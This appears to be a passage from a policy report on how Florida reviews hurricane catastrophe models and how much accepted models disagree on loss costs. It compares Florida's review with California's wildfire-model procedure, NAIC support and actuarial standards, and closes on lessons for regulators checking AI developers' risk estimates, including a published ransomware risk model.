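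The Commission adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts, because that would contradict the nature of modeling. This is fair, since a loss cost is an average over storms that mostly haven't happened, and nobody can look up the right answer. But under this definition a model counts as accurate once it passes the review, so when Yager told Impact Forecasting that its model complied with the standards and was also "sufficiently accurate and reliable" for projecting loss costs, the remark about accuracy added little.

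Two models can both meet the definitions and still disagree widely. In the three-storm example from the first section, the loss cost was $7 or $12 depending on the chance that a modeler gave Storm C. Few severe hurricanes are on record, so two modelers might each justify a different chance and pass the tests on past data. Both models would then be accurate and reliable in the Commission's sense, although at least one of them must be wrong. Because the definition of "reliable" refers to "known bias," a model that overstated every loss by 30% would also count as reliable if nobody had detected the error.

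The Commission considers the figures from accepted models accurate and reliable "given the data and scientific research currently available". People who cite its review elsewhere may leave out that qualification. In testimony included in the North Carolina Rate Bureau's *2014 Homeowners Rate Filing* (2014), a witness from the modeler AIR described the Professional Team's work as "an extensive scientific review". The description is reasonable, but a regulator in another state could easily take it to mean that the reviewers had confirmed AIR's loss figures.

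### How far accepted models differ

The standards leave room for more than one answer, so accepted models can give different loss costs for the same ZIP Code. Heitfield (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board working paper *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, compared the loss costs that seven modelers had reported to the Commission by ZIP Code. For each ZIP Code he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the seven estimates divided by their average. In his 2021 data, it averaged 31% across ZIP Codes and ranged from 15% to 62%.

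The average loss cost was $4.25 per $1,000, with no deductible. For a $300,000 house in a ZIP Code with average values, the expected loss would be $1,275 a year, with a standard deviation of about $400 between models. If the seven estimates followed a bell curve, the lowest would typically be about $740 and the highest about $1,810.

The Commission suspends a model if correcting an error changes one ZIP Code's loss cost by more than 1%, but two accepted models' loss costs for the same house can differ by half or more.

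The models differ less on where the risk is high. Heitfield found that all seven tended to give higher loss costs in the same ZIP Codes, although less consistently than one might expect. They differ in how steeply risk falls from south to north and in how much safer inland areas are. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP Codes, the lowest estimates were close to the average estimates for the next-riskiest quarter.

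Estimates of rare losses also vary widely. In *The Prediction Racket*, a doctoral thesis on how Florida governs hurricane risk, Weinkle (2013) found that estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss ranged from $18 billion to $146 billion across the models accepted under the 2009 standards. That range seems to include the models' 95% uncertainty intervals, so it is wider than the range of their best estimates.

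Reports from North Carolina allow a direct comparison of two modelers, AIR and RMS. Two associations there insure property owners who struggle to find private cover. NCJUA-NCIUA's *AIR Hurricane Summary* and a matching summary for RMS cover the same 235,315 policies on January 1, 2024, and both include demand surge and exclude storm surge. The model versions may not be the ones that Florida accepted, but both modelers have passed the Commission's review since the 1990s.

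| Comparison | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year Florida loss, five accepted models, from the Department of Insurance memorandum cited in 2000 | $23 billion | $83 billion | 3.6 |
| 1-in-100-year Florida loss, models under the 2009 standards, with uncertainty, from Weinkle | $18 billion | $146 billion | 8.1 |
| Average yearly loss, North Carolina associations | $252 million (RMS) | $420 million (AIR) | 1.7 |
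| 1-in-100-year loss, North Carolina associations | $3.8 billion (RMS) | $6.9 billion (AIR) | 1.8 |

The associations collected $598 million in premiums. AIR estimated that hurricane losses would take an average of 70 cents of each premium dollar, while RMS estimated 42 cents. An insurer using RMS's model could conclude that its prices were high enough, while one using AIR's might want to raise them.

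The uncertainty around a single model's estimate is also large. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated in 1999 that a national insurer's 1-in-100-year hurricane loss could plausibly be 50% to 230% of the model's figure, with only a 68% chance that the true value fell within that range (Guy Carpenter, 2011). The broker said in 2011 that better models had since narrowed the range.

### Why models that fit past storms disagree

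Heitfield attributes the modelers' disagreements mainly to their assumptions and judgments, since they all start from the same storm records and have similar information about buildings. Some give less weight to older storms, for example, and they differ in how much they rely on claims, engineering studies and expert opinion to estimate damage. In LSE's *Weathering catastrophic storms* (2017), a philosopher of science traced part of the variety among models to scientists' disagreement over what influences hurricane formation.

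The best evidence on this comes from an experiment by Watson and Johnson. Their 2004 paper, *Hurricane loss estimation models*, noted that proprietary models often differed at least threefold in their loss costs. In a study for North Carolina, they combined nine wind models, four surface friction models and nine damage models from the published literature in every possible way, producing 324 complete models. They tested these against a major insurer's losses from Hurricanes Hugo (1989) and Andrew (1992) and against the total losses from other storms, then calculated yearly loss costs for North Carolina and Florida.

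The combinations that performed well against past losses still gave a wide range of loss costs, similar to the range among the proprietary models. So secrecy cannot be the main reason the proprietary models disagree, and publishing all their code would not make them converge. Watson and Johnson thought better meteorology was the most promising way to improve the models.

Two models can match the claims from the same hurricane and still disagree about the average annual loss. Suppose both estimate that a severe hurricane destroys 40% of the value of the houses it hits, which agrees with the claims from a real storm. For a mild hurricane, one model estimates 4% damage and the other 10%. If a severe storm has a 1% chance a year and a mild one 6%, the models' loss costs are $6.40 and $10.00 per $1,000 of house value. Both models match the severe storm equally well, so its claims give no reason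 to prefer either figure. A real modeler would also have claims from milder storms, but the same problem would arise for kinds of houses or ranges of wind speed with few claims.

Watson and Johnson varied only the wind, friction and damage components. Differing estimates of how often hurricanes strike would presumably widen the range further. Johnson now leads the Professional Team, so their finding can't be dismissed as an outsider's complaint.

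### What an insurer gains from the choice

An insurer cannot alter an accepted model's results, but it can choose which accepted model to use. Suppose the accepted models put the expected hurricane loss on a house at between $1,000 and $1,800 a year, and the regulator allows a premium up to 25% above whichever estimate the insurer submits. The insurer could charge up to $1,250 with the lowest estimate and $2,250 with the highest. If the Commission then accepted a new model with an estimate of $2,200, the insurer could charge up to $2,750, although the risk to the house had not changed.

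Heitfield calls this "cherry picking" and compares it with another explanation, in which insurers dislike uncertainty and set prices as if the most pessimistic model were right. He worked out what would happen to premiums in a simplified market if the highest model estimate rose:

| The regulator's limit on premiums | Insurers indifferent to uncertainty | Insurers averse to uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
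| No limit, or one too high to matter | No change | Premiums rise |
| Set from the regulator's own model | No change | No change |
| Set from the insurer's chosen model | Premiums rise | Premiums rise |

Florida lies somewhere between the last two rows because the Office of Insurance Regulation uses the state's public model in its reviews but also considers the results insurers submit.

Heitfield then looked for the effect in real premiums. His data covered 560 ZIP Codes with 76% of the state's population, and he controlled for average modeled losses, house prices, incomes and population density. He estimated that if the models had disagreed 10% less in 2021, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less that year (roughly 1.5% to 2.7% of the premium). The lower figure comes from comparing 2019 with 2021 within each ZIP Code, which removes the effect of permanent differences between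 places.

Heitfield may have matched premiums with models that insurers could not yet use in their filings. Only six modelers met the Commission's 2017 standards, so Heitfield's seven models were probably those accepted under the 2019 and 2021 standards. The Commission did not accept Impact Forecasting's first model until June 2021, and the Professional Team was still auditing models under the 2021 standards in 2023. The general link between disagreement and premiums could still hold, since the earlier versions probably disagreed in many of the same places, but the uncertainty about the dates weakens the evidence from changes over time.

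Heitfield also says that he cannot distinguish cherry picking from aversion to uncertainty with his data. Cherry picking has practical limits, since an insurer that files with one model for the whole state cannot take the highest estimate in every ZIP Code, and it may lose customers if its price is high.

As one remedy, he suggests requiring insurers to use a blend of models. Florida has allowed property insurers to average accepted models since 2023, but an insurer that wants the highest figure can still file with a single model. Johnson, Simons and Watson (2004), in *Insurance Rate Filings and Hurricane Loss Estimation Models*, described another approach, which they had applied in Florida and North Carolina. The regulator develops a range of plausible rates and compares each filing with it. If the plausible rates for a house ran from $1,000 to $3,000, a request for $2,900 would fall inside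 the range, but the regulator would see that it was near the top and could ask why.

### What recent hurricanes can test

The loss estimates reported in the news after hurricanes such as Irma, Michael, Ian, Helene and Milton are hard to use as a check on the accepted models. They are a separate product, which modelers produce quickly from early information about the storm's path and strength and a rough inventory of insured property. An error may come from any of these inputs rather than from the model. For example, the estimates for Hurricane Charley swung largely because its expected track changed.

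Even the actual losses can take a long time to settle. According to *Catastrophe Models* (2018), the cost of Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria to insurers was still unclear nearly a year later, and disagreement between modelers was adding to the uncertainty. Suppose a model's estimate exactly matches the $100 million an insurer has paid in claims so far. If the total later grows to $130 million, the estimate will be 23% too low.

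The test under Standard S-5 is more informative because the modeler uses an insurer's own policies and claims, and the Professional Team can check the version under review. But outsiders have trouble using it to compare models, because the public comparisons can cover different insurers and modelers may keep the one with Citizens' claims secret. The Commission could require each modeler to publish the ratio of modeled losses to Citizens' actual losses for each storm. Readers could then see which models overestimated or underestimated losses for Irma, Michael and Ian, and the ratios would reveal very little about a model's damage functions.

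Even a perfect match between modeled losses and actual claims would test only part of a model. The loss cost depends on both how much damage storms do and how often they strike. Claims from Hurricane Ian show how much damage its winds did, but not whether a storm like it strikes once in 30 years or once in 100.

Records of past storms can also change after modelers have used them. For example, the National Hurricane Center later raised Hurricane Andrew from category 4 to category 5. Without that change, Florida would have two category 5 landfalls on record since 1900 instead of three. A modeler that had matched Andrew's claims using category 4 winds would have to reconsider its damage functions, because the same damage had apparently taken stronger winds than it had assumed. AIR Worldwide pointed out that modelers had validated their damage functions against billions of dollars of actual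 losses. That is a good reason to trust a model's total losses for storms like those in the data, but a weaker reason to trust its separate estimates of wind speed and of the damage a given wind causes, which matter when the next storm is different.

### Why refusals are rare

The Commission's list of accepted models has 100 entries, counting each modeler once for each edition of the standards it has met. None of the nine modelers missed an edition between its first and its last, so the Commission has never rejected an established modeler for a whole edition and accepted it again later.

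Three of the runs have ended, those of Tillinghast–Towers Perrin, E.W. Blanch and Applied Research Associates, but the list does not give reasons. It also omits applicants that never passed, reviews that ended early because a modeler missed a deadline, and versions that a modeler withdrew, so an outsider cannot calculate a failure rate from it. RMS withdrew its five-year model, for example, but still appears on the list for 2006 because the Commission accepted its long-term version a month later.

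Failed votes are probably rare partly because modelers correct problems beforehand. Before applying, a modeler must have its own experts certify the model. RMS (2023) said in its cover letter that its experts had certified that its model "meets or exceeds" the 2021 standards. If a modeler finds a material error before the Professional Team's visit, it must immediately tell the chair, who can postpone the visit. A modeler that expects to lose the vote also has good reason to fix the problem or withdraw.

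The Commission's audit reports contain many corrections. In 2023, the Commission listed 12 deficiencies in the public model's submission before accepting the model under the 2021 standards. HurLoss 7.0 had 17 unverified standards after its first audit in 2015 and none after the second. A count of final votes would show that both models passed, but not the problems found during review.

Most of the corrections to the public model's submission were to paperwork. One certification form had no signature or date, two flowcharts did not follow the required format, and one sentence was incomplete. Other corrections addressed more substantial problems, including missing loss amounts and missing answers about ZIP Codes. The audits missed a serious error in HurLoss 10.0.

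The review appears to be strict about whether a model does what its documents describe and much more lenient about how high or low its losses are. The Professional Team can find a missing hurricane or a mistake in the code, and the modeler can correct it. The team has no comparable way to show that a justified loss cost of $3 should have been $5. A list of withdrawals and terminated reviews, with the standards at issue, would make it easier to judge how strict the review is.

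### The argument that models are political

Weinkle's thesis makes a broader criticism than Heitfield's. She considered three tests that forecasters use. A forecast has skill if it does better than a simple baseline, such as the long-term average. It is accurate if it corresponds to what happens, and reliable if forecasts and observations are consistent over time. She argued that nobody can properly apply these tests to a catastrophe model, because checking thousands of simulated storms against real ones could take millennia. In her view, the Commission had replaced the ordinary scientific meaning of accuracy with compliance.

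Her argument about time is hard to answer. Suppose a modeler's 1-in-100-year loss is really a 1-in-50-year loss. The chance of at least one loss that large over 30 years would be about 45%, compared with 26% if the modeler were right, so seeing one in that time would barely help anyone tell which estimate is correct. Hemant Shah, RMS's chief executive, made a similar point in defending the company, telling a Florida newspaper that the hurricanes in any period are just one sample from a broad distribution. He was right, but a modeler could use the same reasoning to defend a poor model for decades.

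Weinkle's objection to the Commission's definition of reliability is less convincing. She observed that a model predicting zero Florida hurricanes every year would be consistent but wrong. That model would not meet the definition, which also rules out known bias, because hurricanes made landfall in Florida in 51 of the last 125 years.

Weinkle and Pielke (2017) developed the criticism in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, using examples from Florida rate-making. They questioned the common assumptions that science can accurately measure hurricane risk and that this measurement should dictate the price of insurance. They argued that model builders have to choose among scientists' conflicting theories, and that their choices partly reflect their preferences about outcomes. In their view, the models therefore contain political positions on which knowledge is relevant and which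 risks society should manage.

In 1999, *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* noted that nobody had yet evaluated the models' long-term loss predictions quantitatively against a transparent, objective baseline. Standards S-5 and S-6 now require comparisons with past losses, but the historical average is too uncertain to show much about a model's accuracy. The 1999 paper also summarized supporters' argument that the models use methods similar to those accepted with little controversy in aircraft design, weather prediction and government budgeting. The comparison with weather prediction is weak, because a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained.

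People in the industry often accept the criticism about uncertainty and still defend the models. An insurance executive told Weinkle in an interview that companies blend two leading models, seeking the most accurate estimate. When she asked how he knew that an estimate was accurate, he answered, "You don't. It's not. It never will be," but added that the models were the best tools available. Karen Clark, whose company's model the Commission later accepted, told Insurance Journal in 2008 that standard long-term models were highly uncertain and could lead to bad business decisions if companies used them incorrectly.

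The evidence supports part of Weinkle and Pielke's case. Watson and Johnson showed that many defensible models exist and that the choice among them can change the loss cost severalfold. This does not show that modelers choose components that give the answers they want. Heitfield's results suggest that insurers might select models in a similar way, but he could not prove it. The standards also limit how far modelers can follow their preferences, as they did with RMS's five-year rates, and the accepted models broadly agree on which places are most dangerous.

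Weinkle and Pielke wanted the public debate to focus less on finding the "true" risk and more on managing insurance while acknowledging the uncertainty. Florida's law makes this difficult because an insurer must base its filing on an accepted model, or on an average of several, and section 627.0628 does not require it to report how much the other accepted models differ.

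## How do other insurance reviews of catastrophe models work?

Review by the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology is one of several ways to check a catastrophe model. Florida also funds its own hurricane model, and California reviews wildfire models for a different purpose. Other states rely more on training, advice and the actuaries who use the models. These arrangements differ in who reviews the models, what the public can see, what a good result allows and how long that result lasts.

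### Florida's own hurricane model

A team at Florida International University and partner universities built the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. The Office of Insurance Regulation paid for its development and is still the team's main client, according to Florida International University's *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* (2025). Since 2009 the team has also run the model for more than thirty insurance industry clients, so access seems to have improved since Rollins complained about it in 2008. Insurers pay a fee that covers the cost of running the model, but the Office does not.

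Unlike private modelers, the team has a legal right to insurers' data. Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires residential insurers to provide their claims and details of the insured homes within 30 days of a written request from the Office or the university.

The Commission reviews the public model under the same standards as the private ones, but the law was more lenient toward it at first. The team had until March 1, 2007, to submit the model, and the Office could keep using it to check rate filings unless the Commission found it inaccurate or unreliable.

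The public model is also more open. Pinelli, Murphree and colleagues described it in an early paper as one of the first that scientists could examine in full. In *Distribution Fits for Various Parameters in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, Oxenyuk, Gulati and colleagues (2023) tried alternative distributions for the number of hurricanes in a year, the radius of maximum wind and the shape of the pressure profile. Outsiders can see which distributions a private modeler chose by reading its submission, but they cannot try others in its program.

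That article was not quite an outside test, because three of its four authors worked at Florida International University and one of them, Shahid Hamid, signs the model's submissions to the Commission. The analysis used version 5.0, although Florida International University (2023) had submitted version 8.2 five months before the article came out. Openness is of limited use unless outsiders test the model, and they would have to do so without the insurers' claims reports.

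Florida International University's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the university's public model as an unbiased baseline for reviewing insurers' requests. Comparing an insurer's figures with this baseline can raise questions but rarely settles them. Suppose an insurer's model puts the expected yearly loss on a house at $2,100 and the public model puts it at $1,600. Accepted models commonly differ by that much, so the Office would have reason to ask about the difference but little ground for calling the higher figure wrong.

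The Office also has an awkward role because it pays for the model and judges insurers with it, while one of its actuaries votes on whether the model passes. There is some evidence that it doesn't use the model only to hold prices down. According to *Loss modeling to drive insurance premiums determination*, a page from the United Nations disaster risk agency (UNDRR), the model has led to lower rates in some cases and to higher rates in others to keep insurers solvent.

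### California's procedure for wildfire models

California insurers used to base the wildfire part of their rates on past claims. Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara introduced rules, in force since December 2024, that let them use catastrophe models if they commit to covering more homes in high-risk areas. One option is to reach a market share in those areas equal to 85% of their statewide share, so an insurer with 10% of the state's market would need to cover 8.5% of the homes there.

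Proposition 103, the state's rate-control law, makes the information in a rate filing public, which is a problem for modelers with trade secrets. California's answer is the "pre-application required information determination". Before any insurer files, an official called the Model Advisor reviews a model and lists the information about it that a filing must include. The California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* has these main steps:

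1. A modeler, an insurer or anyone else petitions for a review, or the California Department of Insurance starts one. The Model Advisor gives public notice within three business days.
2. Others can apply to take part. Participants must declare any commercial interest in the model or its competitors and enter into a nondisclosure agreement.
3. Participants can demand documents and testimony from the modeler, bring their own experts and cross-examine everyone else's.
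4. The Model Advisor normally closes the record within 90 business days of the confidentiality order and issues the determination within another 15.

The Model Advisor can withhold some trade secrets from a competitor that takes part, but not from a party that represents consumers. A consumer group can therefore learn trade secrets that the Florida Commission would discuss only in a closed meeting. A modeler can decline to take part, but it must still answer subpoenas. In Florida, a company that doesn't want reviewers to see its model can choose not to apply.

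The listed information becomes public once an insurer files for a rate based on the model. Anything else the participants saw stays confidential. Any insurer can rely on the determination for four years, unless the modeler substantively changes the model.

California's procedure is voluntary, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025). An insurer that skips it has to send the department's full checklist with its filing, as the fire engineer Nathan Wittasek explains in *The First PRID*. The department's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) consists of technical guidelines, disclosures and test cases, a structure much like the Commission's standards, disclosures and forms.

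### The first California reviews

Verisk petitioned on January 2, 2025, and received the first determination on July 24. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took part, along with Stanford researchers and an economist from the research institute RAND. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), the Model Advisor, Kara Voss, held 13 sessions with Verisk and the participants. The group began with an overview, watched the model run as a user would see it, and then went through each component in detail. Voss also supplied test inputs to see how vegetation, building features and policy terms affected the results.

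Voss wrote that the listed information establishes that the model meets the state's standards. This determination has much less legal force than the Commission's acceptance, although it sounds like an approval. Wittasek points out that it does not approve any rate and that each insurer still has to justify the rate it requests.

Voss ended the review of version 22.1 of Cotality's model on May 30, 2025, when the participants had only begun to examine how it generates fires. In the California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025), she noted that the company had released the model in 2022 and that the rules call for the best available science on reducing wildfire risk. She did not say publicly what was missing. Insurers can still file with version 22.1 if they publish whatever the commissioner asks for, whereas a Florida insurer cannot file with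 a hurricane model that the Commission has not accepted.

Karen Clark & Company and Moody's received determinations within about a week of Verisk. Cotality petitioned again in November 2025 with version 25.1, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*. The department's *Initiation of PRID Procedure* (2025) set that review to start on January 5, 2026.

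### What California's critics say

Before Lara adopted the rule, Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected that the department would not have to approve models or require proof that they were reliable and unbiased, and that disclosures would differ from model to model. The checklist partly addresses the disclosure problem, because the department now asks every modeler the same questions. The objection about approval still holds, since an insurer can use a model that Voss has turned down.

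After the reviews, Consumer Watchdog complained in *Broken Promise* that modelers would not have to give regulators or the public access to the models. Julia Borman of Verisk said the public had been able to inspect her company's model, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Calif. wildfire crisis sparks push for public insurance model*. Both accounts are incomplete. Outside groups saw confidential material and questioned the company, but they cannot tell anyone else what they learned. The wider public will see the listed information only after an insurer files, and that information does not include a program people can run.

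Consumer Watchdog added that the modelers' large shareholders gain from high insurance rates. Its main example is Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the insurer GEICO and is the largest shareholder in Moody's. This is a possible motive, but not evidence that any modeler has acted on it.

The practical obstacles to taking part are easier to document. Consumer Watchdog wrote in its petition on Moody's model that it had searched the department's website after reading a news article about another company's request, and had then checked the site every day. The department sent its notice on Karen Clark & Company's model (2025) only to the company, which suggests that no outside group took part in that review.

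Participants also can't claim their costs until the department has decided a rate filing that relied on the determination. The insurer that made the filing then pays them. Wittasek gives the example of a public-interest lawyer who puts $200,000 of time into a review and may wait two years for payment or never receive it.

Consumer Watchdog and the department also disagree about how much homeowners have gained from the rules. According to CalMatters' *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026), Consumer Watchdog counted commitments to write 12,189 new policies, compared with $571 million in rate increases that insurers had requested or won. The commitments equal less than 2% of the 697,000 policies in the FAIR Plan, the state's insurance of last resort. The group's actuary said the count was not exact, and the department called it "incomplete and premature".

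The rules may change. Jane Kim, who claimed victory in the November 2026 election to succeed Lara, plans to review his reforms, according to *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026). She has proposed a mandatory public program for wildfire cover, with premiums based partly on each home's risk, so the state itself would need a good model. According to the California Department of Insurance's *The California Public Wildfire Model*, a 2025 law already provides for a university consortium to develop a public wildfire model, and the department expected to award the first grant in October 2026.

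### States without a review panel

Regulators in any state can get help with catastrophe models from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. An NAIC task force recommended a center of expertise on the models in 2022, and Czajkowski, Gupta and Gardner (2023) reported that it was fully staffed. The center, now called the *Catastrophe Risk Management Center of Excellence*, trains regulators, helps them obtain and understand modelers' documentation, and uses model results in its own research.

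In answers to questions about the proposal, NAIC (2021) stated that the center would neither approve models nor replace the states' own reviews of models and rate filings. Training probably helps regulators ask better questions, but each department still has to decide whether the answers are good enough. As a result, a modeler that satisfies one state may have to start over in another.

A department with few experts could be tempted to rely on Florida's review. There is little evidence that states do so, and much of it comes from modelers, such as AIR's witness in North Carolina. When AIR's hurricane model passed again in 2013, a manager at the company said that certification gave clients more confidence in using AIR's models for all their catastrophe risk management, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIR Hurricane Model Gets Florida Stamp of Approval* (2013). UNDRR calls the Commission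 "the U.S. gold standard". None of this shows that a regulator has approved a rate because of Florida's decision.

Some of the Commission's work would be useful in other states. For example, a program that converts knots to miles per hour correctly for Florida will also do so for South Carolina. But the Commission checks storm frequencies only for Florida and neighboring states, and it tests losses mainly on Florida storms. Its acceptance of a model would give a New York regulator little evidence that the model is right about how often hurricanes reach Long Island or how well the houses there resist wind. It also wouldn't help the regulator choose between accepted models that differ as much as AIR's and RMS's.

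### The actuary's own duty

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) sets professional obligations for American actuaries who select, use, review or evaluate a catastrophe model, whether or not the state reviews models. The Board adopted the original version in 2000, after hurricane and earthquake models had become important in setting rates. The current version also applies to models of terrorism and pandemics.

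The actuary must understand a model's basic components, judge whether it suits the purpose, and make sure that someone has validated it properly. When other experts built the model, the actuary has to consider three things:

- whether its developers are experts in their field
- how far other experts have reviewed it, including any known disagreements that could matter
- whether industry or regulatory standards apply to it, and whether it has a certificate of meeting them

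Acceptance by the Commission counts under the last of these, but it is not decisive. The rule on known disagreements could apply to the Professional Team's dispute over Verisk's winds, and an actuary would have to ask Verisk for the details.

The standard suggests four ways to check a model's results: compare them with another model's, compare them with past events, test whether they are consistent with each other, and see how they change when the inputs change. The Commission's forms include similar checks on a larger scale. Florida's public model is useful for comparing models, and state law gives insurers access to it for evaluations that actuarial standards require. But the Board sets no numerical limits, so the actuary must decide how large a difference between two models is acceptable.

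The Board expects actuaries to judge whether a model's results need adjusting, but Florida law overrides this part of the standard by requiring insurers to use an accepted model's results as they are. The actuary then follows the law and discloses that the law prescribed the method.

Relying on actuaries has an advantage: their duty applies in every state and to uses of models that the Commission never reviews, such as deciding how much reinsurance to buy. But the actuary often works for the insurer that wants the rate. The Board also doesn't require actuaries to disclose confidential information, so a homeowner may learn no more about the model from the actuary's report than from the modeler.

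### The reviews compared

| Arrangement | Who reviews the model | What outsiders can see | What a favorable result allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Commission | Twelve members, after an audit by the Professional Team | The submission and audit report, but no trade secrets | Insurers can use the model in Florida residential filings, without adjusting its results | Until a fixed expiry date, with new standards every two years |
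| Florida's public model | The same reviewers | The same documents, plus methods open to scientists and all assumptions open to insurers | The same use by insurers; the Office also checks filings with it | The same |
| California's procedure | The Model Advisor, with outside participants under a nondisclosure agreement | A list of required information, once an insurer files | Insurers know what to file, but get no approval of a rate | Four years, or until a substantive change to the model |
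| NAIC center | Nobody; the center trains and advises state regulators | Its training and research; regulators also get help with modelers' documentation | No verdict | Continuing support |
| Other states relying on Florida | The Commission, mainly for Florida conditions | Florida's public documents | Nothing formal outside Florida | Until Florida's acceptance of that version expires |
| Actuarial Standard No. 38 | The actuary who uses the model | The actuary's report, where available, with the model's name, how it was validated and any adjustments | The actuary can use the results for that purpose | One assignment |

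## What could regulators take from Florida when they check AI developers' risk models?

Developers of the most advanced AI systems, much like Florida's hurricane modelers, have to judge how likely rare and damaging events are from few past cases, using methods they would rather keep private. An AI risk model is a quantitative estimate of how likely and how large the harms from an AI system are. As of the end of 2026, some rules require developers to assess such harms, but nobody appears to check the resulting figures as closely as the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology checks a loss cost.

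### Which rules ask for an estimate

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose systems, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies commit to develop scenarios in which their system causes serious harm and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies have often overlooked how a system's abilities could lead to harm.

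A company can estimate a risk in words instead of numbers, by rating it "moderate" or "critical", or by pairing a probability such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high". The company also decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it defines by what the system can do. It may leave its risk estimates out of these tiers.

By the time it releases the system, the company must give a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties. The report covers the results of the risk modeling, the assumptions behind it and all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The code does not require the AI Office's approval before release, whereas a Florida insurer cannot use a hurricane model until the Commission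 has accepted it.

The code also calls for independent evaluators to test the AI system. A company can do without them if its system is about as safe as one that already complies with the code, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The evaluators might measure, for example, how many software flaws the system can exploit. The commitment on risk estimates does not require anyone outside the company to rerun the calculation that turns such a finding into a probability of harm.

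American rules are less demanding. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks and to summarize their assessments when they release a new system. It lets developers choose their own methods and does not require an outside audit.

President Trump ordered a voluntary program in June 2026 that lets the government examine advanced AI systems before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that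 oversees all of this.

The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single test method, though the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who audits the auditors and called the issue a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

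An audit of this kind tests compliance. Suppose a company promises to monitor its users' accounts for signs of hacking and estimates that criminals will still use its system in 50 successful attacks a year. An auditor can confirm that the monitoring runs and that alerts reach the right staff, but could pass the company even if the true number of attacks were 500. To find that error, a reviewer would have to examine how the company arrived at 50, as the Commission's Professional Team does for estimates of hurricane losses.

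### A published AI risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk model that a reviewer could examine in this way. Murray and eight co-authors worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. The paper models nine scenarios in which criminals or governments use AI in cyberattacks. For each one, it first estimates the yearly loss without AI and then how much AI would add.

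They show their full working for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. In this scenario, the criminals steal the company's data, lock its files and demand payment. The expected yearly loss is the product of four factors:

| Factor, without AI | Central estimate | Plausible range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | Industry counts of ransomware gangs |
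| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | The group's working time, and reported successes |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A range for each stage of the attack | Security surveys and expert judgment |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom, $0.3 million to $1.5 million in recovery costs | Surveys of victims |

These figures imply 128 successful attacks a year. Murray and colleagues rounded the loss per attack to $0.8 million, which gives $102 million a year.

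The first factor shows how much such a number depends on judgment. The team started with about 700 criminals or gangs that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of around ten people and that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, which leaves 80. About 40% of those both steal and lock data, which leaves 32, and 29% of attacks begin with the type of software flaw in the scenario. That gives about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten. If the other factors stay the same, moving from one end of this factor's range to the other changes the yearly loss from $10 million to $410 million.

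However, Murray and colleagues used 32% instead of 29% for the last step when they calculated the ends of the range. With 29%, the upper end would be 36 groups instead of 39 before rounding, so the slip hardly matters. But the Professional Team looks for inconsistencies like this, and an outsider can find this one only because Murray and colleagues published their arithmetic.

They also compared the result with real payments. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for roughly 100 criminals. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much per person, ransoms would total $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. The comparison is useful but covers only the ransoms, not the recovery costs that make up about 80% of the estimated loss per attack.

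To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of hacking problems for AI systems, and ranked the problems by difficulty. They then asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given level. For each combination of factor and level, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The experts revised their answers after a group discussion. A computer program then repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

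The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Because the work was so demanding, the team used human experts for only one scenario. For all nine scenarios, a language model played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The estimated increase in total loss could differ more than tenfold between the two groups.

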